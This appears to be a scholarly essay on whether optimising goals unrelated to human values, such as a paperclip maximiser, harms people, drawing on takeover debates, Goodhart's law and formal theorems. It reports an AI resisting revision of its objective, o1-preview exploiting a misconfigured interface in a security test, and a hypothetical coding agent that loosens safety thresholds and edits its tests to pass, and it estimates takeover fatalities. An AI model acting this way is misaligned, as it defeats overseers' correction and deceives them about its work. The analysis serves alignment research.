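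They consider two remedies. The first is to require the agent to keep every attribute omitted from its objective at its present level. Any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then also a gain for people. In the recommendation example, this would prevent the fall to 14.1 but also the rise to 20, since the system could only reach 20 by giving up some diversity and wellbeing. The second is for people to revise the objective as conditions change. Together, the two remedies can lead to the best possible state, but only if people can keep revising the objective, and a paperclip maximiser would resist those revisions.

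### What survives of the model

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the first theorem but criticises the use of compactness to explain when an incomplete objective does harm. One of his objections is that compactness doesn't guarantee harm. In his example, the world has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, but the agent maximises x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty, and ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the world started at (3, 3), utility has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), compactness still holds, but utility has risen from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty reached zero before its loss could outweigh the gain in happiness.

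The condition also excludes too much. It fails for every utility function that cannot fall below some level. Many people would say there is a limit to how bad things can get, and an incomplete objective can still do damage in such a world. If true utility in Neth's example is compressed to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states, the agent still ends in the same corner.

Neth suggests two other conditions. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, is that in every possible state that is best for people, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. The agent drives all the omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it never reaches a best state. The stronger one, Actual Balance, is that some omitted feature is above its floor now, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse for people than the present one. Under this condition, the agent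 eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

The two conditions match two of the baselines from the town with five plans. Minimal Balance implies a loss compared with an agent that maximises wellbeing, and Actual Balance implies a loss compared with the starting state. By the first comparison, people in Neth's example lose about 2.4 wherever they start. By the second, they lose 1.75 if they start at (3, 3) but gain 0.25 if they start at (2, 2).

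Neth also points out that the first theorem does not use the assumption that people value what the agent maximises, so it can apply to the paperclip maximiser, whose product people hardly care about. Actual Balance is plausible here too, because a world in which people have no food or shelter is worse than the present one, however many paperclips it contains. If people do care about the agent's product, they can benefit when the agent drives other things to their floors. In Neth's example, x + y ≤ 5 and people's utility is x + 2y, so an agent that maximises y alone and leaves x at its floor does exactly what people would want.

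All these results describe where the process ends. They don't show how fast it gets there, which Neth says would require further assumptions about how the agent moves from state to state. For example, a paperclip maker that takes two centuries to reduce homes to zero may power the town for the first century. The results also don't apply if other events keep the agent from reaching its maximum.

### Where the competition weakens

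The first theorem requires a constraint that tightens whenever people get more of anything. Some things people value, such as jokes and friendships, use almost none of the resources useful for making paperclips, although the people who enjoy them need food. If two quantities depend on entirely separate resources, maximising one does not constrain the other, and the agent has no reason to raise or lower it.

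People can also add to the agent's resources by working. Suppose the agent has 10 units of material, a home and a box of paperclips each use 1, and workers living in the first two homes each bring in 3 more. The agent makes 10 boxes with no homes, 14 with two and 13 with three, so it will provide two homes. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the first two homes increase the material available. Further homes only compete with paperclips for material, so the agent won't provide them for anyone else in the town.

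The theorem also requires an objective that can always go higher. An agent that wants only 100 paperclips might make them and stop. But if it can't be certain that it has counted correctly, it can still raise the probability of having 100 by making more, checking them again and guarding them. It would stop only if a high enough probability satisfied its goal. Even then, Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), the agent might build a successor that maximises, since the successor would also produce a good enough result. This shows only that the agent might do so, because many plans would satisfy it and the argument gives it no reason to prefer this one.

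Yudkowsky also argues, more simply, that a company would consider an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody a failed product, and would build another. He expects firms to keep training systems to solve harder problems, and this training to make the systems more persistent. His example is OpenAI's o1-preview, which had to break into a computer and find a secret text as part of a security test. The target computer had failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the text. This is good evidence of persistence but weaker evidence of an unlimited goal, because the task was complete once the model had the text. But if many companies build many agents, a single agent with an unlimited goal would be enough to create competition for all resources.

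An agent with diminishing returns in its own goal still has a reason to acquire more material. If it values paperclips by the square root of their number, the millionth is worth far less to it than the first, but it still prefers a million to 999,999 and has no other use for the material. Diminishing returns do make it more cautious. In the earlier choice between 151 paperclips from trade and a gamble on 300 from seizure, the agent would need about a 71% chance of success to justify an attack, up from about half.

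They matter most when the agent gives some slight value to people as well. Suppose it controls 20 units and values a home at 1% of a box of paperclips. If its goal is simply P + 0.01H, where P is boxes of paperclips and H is homes, it puts all 20 units into paperclips. If its goal is log P + 0.01 log H, it puts about 0.2 units into homes, and would do so however rich it became. Slight concern can therefore lead to nothing or to a small share, depending on the shape of the goal. (An objective that includes every attribute is not enough by itself to protect people, as the next section explains.)

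### Would an agent leave people a small share?

In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' conclusion that a superintelligence would leave the earth alone because the resources in space are enormous compared with what people use. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, the earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a gap for its sunlight would reduce the machine's energy supply by that fraction. The same fraction of the $170 billion that he gives as the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that an agent with no interest in people will not give up even a tiny part of its energy for them, just as Arnault won't send a stranger $77.18 merely because he can afford it.

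A maximiser that cares only about paperclips would take the energy that human bodies run on, however little that is. Yudkowsky calculates that each body uses about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, far less than the sunlight now falling on the earth. The maximiser also couldn't get its energy and material elsewhere, because, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

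Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, also argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent machine will take both the Sun and the earth's living matter, as long as the living matter yields more energy than collecting it uses. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks removing people would be easier for the machine than guarding against them.

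In a reply to Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. With so little to gain, he argued, even a very weak preference for or against people's survival would decide whether it killed them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano expects the preferences of AI systems to be messy, as human ones are, and he doesn't see how anyone can be confident that they would include no concern for people. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, largely agreed. In response to Soares's point about rivals, he added that several superintelligent guards for every person would take up far less than a trillionth of the machine's resources.

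Much of this dispute arises because the two sides are discussing different agents. Suppose an agent's goal is the share of all resources that it turns into paperclips, plus a bonus w if people survive. If sparing people takes a share c of the resources, the agent spares them when w is greater than c. Yudkowsky and Soares take w to be exactly zero, as it is for a true paperclip maximiser, so the agent won't spare people if doing so takes any resources at all. Soares says his post is about that case, though he also thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. Christiano is asking about the systems that companies might build, for which nobody knows w. His reply therefore doesn't change the conclusion about a true paperclip maximiser, which would spare people only if it had some other reason to keep them alive.

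Soares does suggest a reason to spare people. A machine may be unsure what other powerful beings exist and how they would treat an AI that destroyed its makers. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that sparing people would increase its resources by 1%, the expected gain would be 10⁻⁸ of its resources, about twenty times what it would lose by leaving people their sunlight. Soares finds arguments of this type implausible, though he doesn't rule out that an AI might store people's minds and sell them to aliens. Because sparing people would take so few resources, weak reasons could also decide the matter against them. A one-in-a-million chance that sparing people would reduce the machine's resources by 1% would be just as good a reason to kill them.

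Even an agent with some concern for people might not protect them. Soares thinks an agent that cared about something like humans might replace them with a version it liked better, just as people who preserve a wilderness may alter it to suit their tastes. In the LessWrong comments on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader noted that Arnault has given large sums to charity, about $100 million by another commenter's estimate, which is more than a million times $77. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, and that humanity would have to be among the causes the machine chose. Another argued that caring a little may not be enough, because if the machine would pay only a dollar for someone's survival and has already dismantled the earth around her, a dollar won't buy her air and shelter in space.

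Sparing people would also delay an AI's growth. Christiano thinks people are more likely to die because rapid industrial growth wrecks the climate than because they lose sunlight, and he guesses that keeping the earth habitable would slow an AI down by about a month. That delay would hardly matter to a patient agent, but an agent that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose about 0.08% of the value it hoped for, which is some 800,000 times a billionth. A month could also matter a great deal to an AI at war with another one, because the faster side might take most of the resources. Christiano considers such a war the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

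He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and believed Soares and Yudkowsky put it closer to 99%. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, eventually estimated a 40% chance that a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals would kill more than half of humanity, and a 20% chance that it would kill more than 99%. These figures are personal judgements and include deaths from fighting as well as from the loss of resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives Greenblatt's later view that large fractions of people would die but that extinction is unlikely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

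## The view that correlated quantities part under strong optimisation

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that an agent could have nearly all of people's values and still produce a future with "almost nothing of worth". If he is right, an ordinary correlation between paperclips and wellbeing gives people little protection. Such a correlation comes from towns where nobody has pushed paperclip production near its limit. People might still survive an AI that cared about them only slightly, if it was willing to leave them a small share of its resources.

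### Values with one part missing

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one element from a complete set of human values. A mind that never got bored might replay one excellent experience for ever. A mind that wanted to feel it had made a discovery or found love, but didn't care whether it had, might live in a permanent daydream. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might go on making real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't certain that this is possible. He claimed that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but he didn't claim this of every value.

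Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without anything like boredom. An agent that never tries anything new will miss better options, but he thinks most maximisers would explore only while it was useful, and would then repeat the best option they had found. People like novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve, and other minds need not share this preference.

However, a quantity can be plentiful even when nobody aims at it. One reply to *On the fragility of values*, a forum post on the same subject, gives the example of carbon dioxide, which people now produce in large amounts without trying to. Wellbeing could likewise be a by-product of paperclip production, as it is when the large factory powers the town.

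The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, sets out the best general argument he has found for Yudkowsky's view. Two goals may correlate within the small range of options an agent normally considers, but a powerful agent searches a much larger range, where the correlation may fail. If it does, the option the agent likes best is no better for the other goal than an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone. Carlsmith adds that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down.

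Carlsmith also notes that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his friends would be happy for everyone to live inside a device that supplied perfect experiences, which Yudkowsky regards as a ruined future. If every small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, those friends and Yudkowsky would be paperclip maximisers to each other, and so would most other pairs of people. Carlsmith thinks many people would make a far better future than one full of paperclips. Some differences between goals must therefore matter much more than others.

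### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) adopts a list of four mechanisms behind this effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described in 2018. The same mechanisms can separate any two quantities that usually rise together, so they can apply to paperclips and wellbeing even though nobody chose paperclips as a measure of wellbeing.

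| Form | Why the correlation fails | With paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A very high score usually reflects luck as well as the thing that matters | The town with the most paperclips has good managers, who also help its residents, and a rich seam of iron, which doesn't |
| Extremal | The search leaves the range in which the correlation held | Bigger factories make for happier towns until a factory needs the land under the houses |
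| Causal | Both quantities depend on something else, so raising one does nothing for the other | Rich towns have more paperclips and better hospitals, but a delivery of paperclips cures nobody |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a different goal manipulates the measure | A town licenses the machine that residents rate most highly, so a paperclip maximiser bribes them until it has the licence |

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post with the same list, illustrates the regressional form with basketball. Height helps, but the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates the causal form with language models. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a system that learns to judge answers by length will reward padding.

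*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The objection has some merit, because random error in the measure does much less damage than the other mechanisms can.

### Imperfect correlation without harm

Suppose paperclips and wellbeing both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, across a large set of plans, and that they have a correlation r of 0.8. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. If the two are also jointly normal, so that the relation between them is the same at every level, then

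E[W | P = p] = r × p.

A plan that is 4 standard deviations above average in paperclips is therefore, on average, 3.2 above average in wellbeing. Individual plans scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.6. Only about one such plan in twenty million would be below average in wellbeing.

Under these assumptions, a more thorough search is better for people. About one plan in a billion is more than 6 standard deviations above average in paperclips, and an agent that found one would raise wellbeing by at least 4.8 standard deviations on average. Even with a correlation of 0.1, a plan 4 standard deviations above average in paperclips would raise wellbeing by 0.4 on average.

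People still gain less than they would from an agent that pursues wellbeing itself. If that agent could find a plan that scores 4 for wellbeing, the paperclip maximiser's plan, at 3.2, falls short by 0.8. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this a "weak Goodhart" effect, in which the plan with the most extreme value of one quantity doesn't have the most extreme value of the other. Imperfect correlation alone means people miss part of a possible gain, but it doesn't leave them worse off than under a random plan.

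### Heavy tails

Many real quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values much more often than a bell curve would predict. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how heavy tails affect an optimiser. It deals with language models that learn from human ratings, but the mathematics also applies to paperclips.

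Suppose the number of paperclips, in suitable units, is P = W + X, where W is wellbeing and X is everything else about a plan that affects output. The agent picks at random among all plans with P of at least t. Kwa and colleagues proved that if X is independent of W and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected wellbeing approaches its average over all plans as t grows, even though the agent makes more and more paperclips. If instead the tail of X falls away faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and wellbeing has no upper limit, expected wellbeing also rises without limit.

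An extreme sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme part. Record paperclip output, for example, could come from a fairly good plan and a fairly rich seam of iron, or from an ordinary plan and an extremely rich seam. The first explanation is more likely if the richness of seams follows a bell curve, because extremely rich seams are then so rare, but the second is more likely if the distribution is heavy-tailed.

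The next table compares two cases in which W is normal and the correlation between P and W is 0.8. In the middle column, X is normal too. In the last column, X follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has a central hump but has much heavier tails than the normal distribution. All figures are in standard deviations above average.

| Paperclips | Expected wellbeing, normal X | Expected wellbeing, heavy-tailed X |
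|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.3 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart from ordinary plans alone, but at 10 standard deviations, people have gained 8.0 in one and almost nothing in the other.

In the last column, plans with more paperclips have less wellbeing on average once output is high enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this a strong form of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if the discrepancy between a measure and a goal has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the top values of the measure. When the discrepancy was normally distributed, they found only a very weak effect.

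A negative correlation at the top doesn't mean that the agent harms anyone. In the table, wellbeing falls back towards its average but never drops below it. It would drop below only if making the extra paperclips harmed people, and then X would no longer be independent of W. Competition for resources creates this dependence, as when the agent converts the town.

Dependence between X and W can also cancel the gain from optimisation, even when neither has a heavy tail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, X averages zero at every level of W but varies only where W lies within one standard deviation of its average. Towns with record output will then nearly all have middling wellbeing, so their expected wellbeing stays within one standard deviation of the average however high output goes. Kwa and colleagues expect errors to depend on the true goal in practice. They think this dependence explains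 why strong optimisation made results worse in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although the learned measures Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails.

Paperclip production cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because the supply of steel is finite. But Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over the values it can take. Paperclip production plausibly qualifies for an agent whose options range from running a workshop to converting a planet into paperclips.

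### Goals that match almost everywhere

Another way to test Carlsmith's argument is to ask how closely a goal must match human values before maximising it is safe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an agent, check that its goal is close enough to human values, and then let it optimise the world with more and more power. The paper calls a goal catastrophic if the value to people falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's power grows without limit, whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

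In their simplest example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Both trains can go straight on, either can turn, or both can turn and crash.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four states, but if it is capable, it will still cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that a goal can be catastrophic even if it gives the wrong value to only one state, provided the world has finitely many states and people rate none of them as perfect. A junction with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 settings, so the agent could agree with people about all but one of them and still cause the worst accident.

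A few perfect states make the test easier to pass. If people rate m states as perfect, and their ratings take at least three different values, a catastrophic goal must be wrong about at least m + 1 states. The agent has to undervalue all the perfect states, since otherwise it might settle in one, and it has to overvalue a terrible one.

The result is worse when the states form a continuous range. Suppose researchers can guarantee that the agent's values differ from people's by no more than a small amount α, except on a small fraction β of states. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any α and β above zero, a catastrophic goal can still meet this guarantee. To build one, they start from human values, find the worst state, and add a narrow spike there that rises to the maximum value of 1. Further small changes make the spike the highest point. The spike can be narrow enough to fit inside the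 fraction β, and a sufficiently powerful optimiser ends up at its peak.

Random testing is a poor way to find such a spike. If the spike covers a billionth of all states, a million random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. An agent that tried states at random would have as much trouble finding it as the testers, but one that reasoned backwards from its goal might find it directly.

These theorems prove that such goals exist, but not how likely anyone is to build one. Cross and colleagues say that the goal with the spike isn't particularly natural, and they expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be good for people. To put a probability on catastrophe, they would need to know how often training produces each possible goal. They consider assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so choosing a different language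 can make the probability of any given goal as large or as small as one likes.

A paperclip maximiser's simple goal gives the highest score to converting the town, even though paperclips and wellbeing correlate at 0.89 across the town's plans when conversions are rare. This can happen without an unnatural spike in the goal. The railway and spike theorems describe goals that go wrong despite being close to human values almost everywhere, whereas a paperclip goal was never close to human values.

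A guarantee without exceptions would protect people much better. If the agent's values differ from people's by at most α in every state, people lose at most 2α, because the agent can overvalue the state it chooses by at most α and undervalue the state that is best for people by at most α. *On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that values are reasonably robust once somebody has spelled them out in full, but that the attempt to define them is fragile.

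### The right list at the wrong rates

When a goal omits something people care about, the agent can drive that thing to its minimum by using the resources for something else. Cross and colleagues show that a goal that includes everything people care about may also be unsafe, because the agent can exchange one thing for another at the wrong rate.

They imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. Suppose people value a point of satisfaction at 20 meals, while the agent values it at 5. The values for some invented menus are as follows.

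| Menu | Meals | Satisfaction | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 60 | 6 | 180 | 90 |
| Fine | 20 | 9 | 200 | 65 |
| Wasteful | 50 | 5 | 150 | 75 |

The agent serves the cheap menu, which is the worst of the four for people. No agent that wants more of both would serve the wasteful menu, since the ordinary one produces more meals and happier customers. The other three menus make up the Pareto frontier.

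Cross and colleagues prove the general rule for any bounded feasible set. In the limit of strong optimisation, a goal that rises with every attribute people care about can keep them at or below a given level of value if and only if some point on the frontier is worth no more than that level to them. Counting every attribute therefore guarantees people at least the value of the worst point on the frontier. How good that guarantee is depends on the environment. Burning half of the restaurant's cheap meals would leave people even worse off, but no agent of this kind would choose to do so, even if it could.

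The frontier in the town with five plans has two points, conversion and the large factory that powers the town. An agent that maximises P + wW, with w positive, will convert the town if w is below 0.375, because 10 is then more than 7 + 8w. If conversion is impossible, the frontier contains only the large factory, and every agent that wants both paperclips and wellbeing will build it, however it weighs the two. Cross and colleagues call feasible sets of this type "sturdy" and think they are unusual.

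### Why an unrelated goal might do worse than chance

A paperclip goal contains almost no information about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a goal must contain before a very capable agent can maximise it safely. They consider goals that depend only on outcomes, such as maximising the number of paperclips, and compare two ways of acting in ignorance.

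An agent might follow a random plan. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will fall over and lie there, doing no good but little damage. An agent might instead understand its environment perfectly and maximise a random goal, such as the output of an untrained network that scores camera images. A superintelligent robot with that goal would do everything in its power to reach high-scoring outcomes, which might look nothing like the present world. Most arrangements of the world are bad for people, and only a competent agent can bring them about.

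The same reasoning explains why an agent with a partly correct goal can be dangerous. Their example is a superintelligent coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it couldn't list all the others in advance.

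### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let s be the level of value to people that counts as safe, and let u be slightly more than people can expect if the agent maximises an unrelated goal (their average result under the best such goal, plus half a standard deviation). Let a be the attainability, which is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring that outcome about. The probability is an average over all the environments the agent might turn out to be in. Then a goal that achieves at least s must contain at least

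(1/a) × [ s log(s/u) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − u)) ]

bits of information about what people want, with logarithms to base 2. The expression in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. With s = 0.5 and u = one in a million, it is about 9 bits.

The factor 1/a arises because the designer has to choose the goal before knowing which outcomes will be possible. Suppose outcomes come in 1,000 separate batches and only one, which nobody can predict, will be available. The agent takes whichever available outcome its goal ranks highest. For people to be safe, the goal must rank a safe outcome highest in most batches. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one batch doesn't help with the next, so the designer has to supply about 9 bits for each, or about 9,000 in all.

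Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for the coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe goal would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But specifying a safe outcome takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. If one in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to specify one. Safe outcomes might be rare enough to require terabytes if an outcome is a complete record of everything that happens, because nearly all possible records are noise. The size of the bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as an outcome.

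### Two assumptions behind the bound

The bound matters only if random action is much better for people than the pursuit of an unrelated goal. Marklund and colleagues assume this gap and support it with the story of the robot. The assumption is plausible where a capable agent can remake the world and one acting at random can't. But a robot whose goal is to see a certain image might print it and hold it in front of its camera. This would harm nobody unless the robot also tried to keep the image there for ever.

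The gap also depends on the environment. In the original town, people do much better under a random plan than under the paperclip maximiser, but if conversion is impossible they do better under the maximiser.

Another assumption is that people's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about their opinion of any other. A designer who knew that people liked a world where Anna drinks tea could not infer from this whether they would like the same world with Anna drinking coffee. Marklund and colleagues recognise this as a limitation. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, where people value everything in a group equally but their opinion of one group is still independent of their opinion of the others. In this version, *a* is the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the group.

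They argue that grouping is unlikely to help the designer much. Their argument relies on a special case, in which chance plays no part once the agent has chosen its plan and the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with one chance in 1,000 of being possible. If they are possible only together, the agent can reach the group one time in 1,000, and the goal still needs 9,000 bits. If each is possible independently of the others, at least one almost certainly will be, and the bound falls to 9 bits.

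Real outcomes lie between these extremes. A fire that destroys the town rules out many good futures at once, so the outcomes in a group tend, to some extent, to be possible or impossible together. But the residents are alive and well in a great many futures, and a capable agent that couldn't reach one of these could usually reach another. The independence assumption therefore makes a safe goal look harder to specify than it probably is. However, the theorem gives only a minimum number of bits, so a low bound doesn't show that a few bits would be enough.

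The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of which outcomes are possible. This is doubtful too, because the world people already live in shapes many of their wants.

### Limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Given any limit above zero, however small, on the information a goal can contain, some goal within that limit makes people better off than the best random policy does, provided the agent optimises it only moderately. The result requires that some of the best random policies turn out better than others, so that optimising the goal can favour the better ones.

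In the version of the town where conversion accounts for 1% of plans and the other four share the rest equally, suppose an agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to its usual frequency times e^(λP), where λ measures optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent follows the usual frequencies. As λ grows, it behaves more like a pure maximiser.

| Pressure λ | Chance of conversion | Expected wellbeing |
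|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.2 |
| 0.4 | 8% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 42% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.5 |

For very small λ, expected wellbeing changes in proportion to the covariance of P and W, which has the same sign as their correlation. Their correlation is 0.89, so a little optimisation increases expected wellbeing. If all five plans were equally frequent, the correlation would be −0.03 and even slight optimisation would reduce it. When λ is large, the plans' usual frequencies hardly matter, and expected wellbeing depends mainly on the plan with the most paperclips.

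Raising λ from 0 to 0.4 increases expected wellbeing by 1.4, but it also increases the chance of losing the town from 1% to 8%. Somebody who thought no ordinary gain could make up for losing the town would prefer no optimisation at all.

Cross and colleagues suggest limiting the agent by making it a quantiliser, a design Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of plans, weighting each by its frequency. An agent that used the top tenth would convert the town one time in ten and otherwise build the large factory, which gives an expected wellbeing of 7.2. An agent that used only the top hundredth would always convert the town.

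The type of limit on optimisation matters as well as its strength. Designers often penalise an AI for departing from its usual behaviour, and measure the departure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward has a heavy tail, an agent can raise its average reward without limit while keeping this divergence arbitrarily close to zero. It can do this by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally doing something with an enormous reward.

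For example, suppose an agent ordinarily has a one in a billion chance of choosing a plan that yields ten million extra paperclips. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 gains about 100 paperclips on average, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0001. If the plan destroys the town, the danger to the residents is 10,000 times greater. A quantiliser that used the top tenth of plans could make the danger at most ten times greater, because using the top fraction q of plans can't multiply the chance of any plan by more than 1/q.

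## The view that the answer depends on the environment and must be measured there

How much optimisation the town can withstand depends on which plans exist there and how common they are. Some researchers generalise from cases like this one and hold that whether two goals agree or conflict depends on the environment and the set of plans considered.

If this view is right, every general answer relies on an assumption that is true in some environments. People who expect to gain from trade assume that trade is the machine's best plan. People who expect competition assume a constraint that tightens whenever anyone gets more of anything. People who expect a correlation to fail assume that the agent can reach plans where it no longer holds.

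### One pair of goals in three environments

Suppose an agent controls a town where paperclips (P) and wellbeing (W) can each range from 0 to 10.

In the first environment, the town has 10 tonnes of steel, and each tonne can make either one unit of paperclips (P) or water pipes that provide one unit of wellbeing (W), so the two goals share a constraint. In the second, a river floods both the factory and the houses. A wall of height h protects both, and P and W each equal h, so the goals share a prerequisite. In the third, the factory runs on an ore that nobody else wants, and wellbeing depends on a hospital. The agent could run the hospital well or badly without affecting the factory, so the goals have no link.

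| Environment | Feasible set | The maximiser's result | r, if all feasible points are equally frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared constraint | Triangle: P + W ≤ 10 | P = 10, W = 0 | −0.5 |
| Shared prerequisite | Line: P = W | P = 10, W = 10 | 1 |
| No link | Square: any P with any W | P = 10, W undetermined | 0 |

The goals are the same in every row. In the last row, wellbeing depends on something other than the agent's goal, such as whether the agent leaves the hospital as it found it. Real environments combine these cases. A town may need the wall before it can produce anything, and then have to divide its steel.

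### Measures for games

Game theorists study small environments in which the players' strategies together determine everyone's payoff. Two extremes are easy to classify. In a constant-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a common-payoff game both players always receive the same amount.

In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, posted a question about defining alignment in a simple setting. He asked how to place all other games between these extremes. He wanted a number that could differ depending on which player was serving the other, since one player may serve another who does nothing in return. He also wanted the number to stay the same if a player's payoffs were doubled or if 3 were added to all of them.

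Correlating the two players' payoffs over all possible outcomes is simple but has three drawbacks. The correlation is the same in both directions, it treats all outcomes as equally likely, including those that neither player would ever choose, and it depends on how finely one divides the options. In the town with five plans, r is about −0.03. If the agent could convert the town with any of five different machines, and each counted as a separate plan, r would fall to about −0.50, although the town and the agent's choice would be the same.

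Turner considers his question solved by a definition from Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher. Hold player A's strategy fixed, and let U(β) be the payoff that A can expect if player B plays β. Then

alignment of B with A = (U(β) − min U) / (max U − min U),

where the minimum and maximum run over everything B could have played. B scores 0 for doing the worst it could for A and 1 for doing the best.

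In the game where people and an AI can each ignore or attack the other, if the AI attacks while people ignore it, people get nothing when they could have had 3,000, so the AI scores 0. The AI gets 5,000 when people could have held it to 1,000, so people score 1.

B's own goal doesn't appear in the formula, so finding out what that goal leads to requires an assumption about how B plays, for instance that B always makes its best reply to A. Under this assumption, B scores 0 in a constant-sum game and 1 in a common-payoff game, provided its choice makes any difference to A.

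Kosoy notes that assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, can leave the score undefined. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. At equilibrium A shows heads half the time, so A's expected payoff is the same whatever B does, and the formula gives 0/0. Kosoy suggests letting B choose after seeing A's strategy.

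The town makes no choice in the five-plan example, so the formula needs only the wellbeing the maximiser brings about and the lowest and highest wellbeing it could have brought about.

| Plans available | Wellbeing under the maximiser | Worst and best available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, including conversion | 0 | 0 and 8 | 0 |
| Day-and-night factory in place of conversion | 3 | 2 and 8 | 0.17 |
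| The first four only | 8 | 2 and 8 | 1 |
| Idle or workshop only | 4 | 2 and 4 | 1 |

The score goes from 0 to 1 when conversion disappears, as it should. But the last two rows have the same score despite very different levels of wellbeing, because the formula compares each agent only with what was possible for that agent.

It is also sensitive to plans that the agent would never follow. Suppose the agent could poison the river, which would make no paperclips and lower wellbeing to −8. Adding this option would raise the score for converting the town to 0.5, since 0 is halfway between −8 and 8, without making the residents any better off.

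### Separating alignment from cooperation

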